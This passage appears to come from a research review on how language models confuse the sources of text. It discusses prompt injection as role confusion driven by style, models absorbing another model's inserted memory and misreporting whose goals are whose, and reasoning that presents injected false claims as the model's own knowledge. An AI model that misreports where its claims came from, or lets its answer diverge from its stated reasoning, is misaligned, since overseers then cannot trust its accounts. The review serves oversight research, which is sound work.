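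In variable binding terms, the source of a text is a role and the text is its filler. A model that mixes up two sources may have lost the binding, or it may have learned in training that text of a certain style usually comes from a certain source, and rely on the style even when the label is clear. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) supports the second explanation, because it finds that models' internal signals of who is speaking follow a text's style more than its label. *A replication of Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* argues that it is harder to establish that these signals cause the mistakes, partly because rewriting a text in a different style changes many other things about it.

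The two explanations predict different errors. Lost bindings should become more common as the number of sources grows, and should mix up sources in either direction. A habit of trusting style should cause errors even with a single passage, always towards the source the style suggests. Ferreira's listeners made a similar error when they followed expectation instead of grammar. A good experiment would vary the number of sources and the style separately.

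Another kind of confusion looks more like missing bindings. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), one model receives another's internal memory directly rather than as text, and each model has its own priority for the task. The receiver sometimes gave its partner's priority as its own. Moving the shared memory to a different place made this rarer, and a Qwen model then gave its own priority 95 per cent of the time. But the receiver still couldn't match each priority to the right model, because the move had only reduced the influence of the partner's priority.

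The receiver's own reports didn't reveal the problem. When the researchers asked Qwen whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, it answered yes 1 per cent of the time when no memory was shared, 96 per cent of the time when its partner's memory was inserted, and 94 per cent of the time when the inserted memory was a copy of its own. Across the two models in the study, these reports separated foreign memories from copies with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.52 to 0.57, barely better than chance (0.5). This matters more if agents start to communicate in this way, because a reviewer would have no written message to check.

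Written reasoning can misreport sources too. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models documents with false answers. In 3.6 to 15.2 per cent of the cases where a model followed the document, depending on the model, its reasoning presented the false claim as its own independent knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, though a corrected estimate puts that rate at about 9 per cent. After reading a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska.

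Versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek that reason at length did this slightly less often than the standard versions, but the differences were two to five answers out of roughly 250 to 300 per model, too few to show that longer reasoning helps. In one case, Gemini's answer followed the document even though its reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. An overseer who wants to know where a claim came from should search the documents the model received, because the model's account may name the wrong source.
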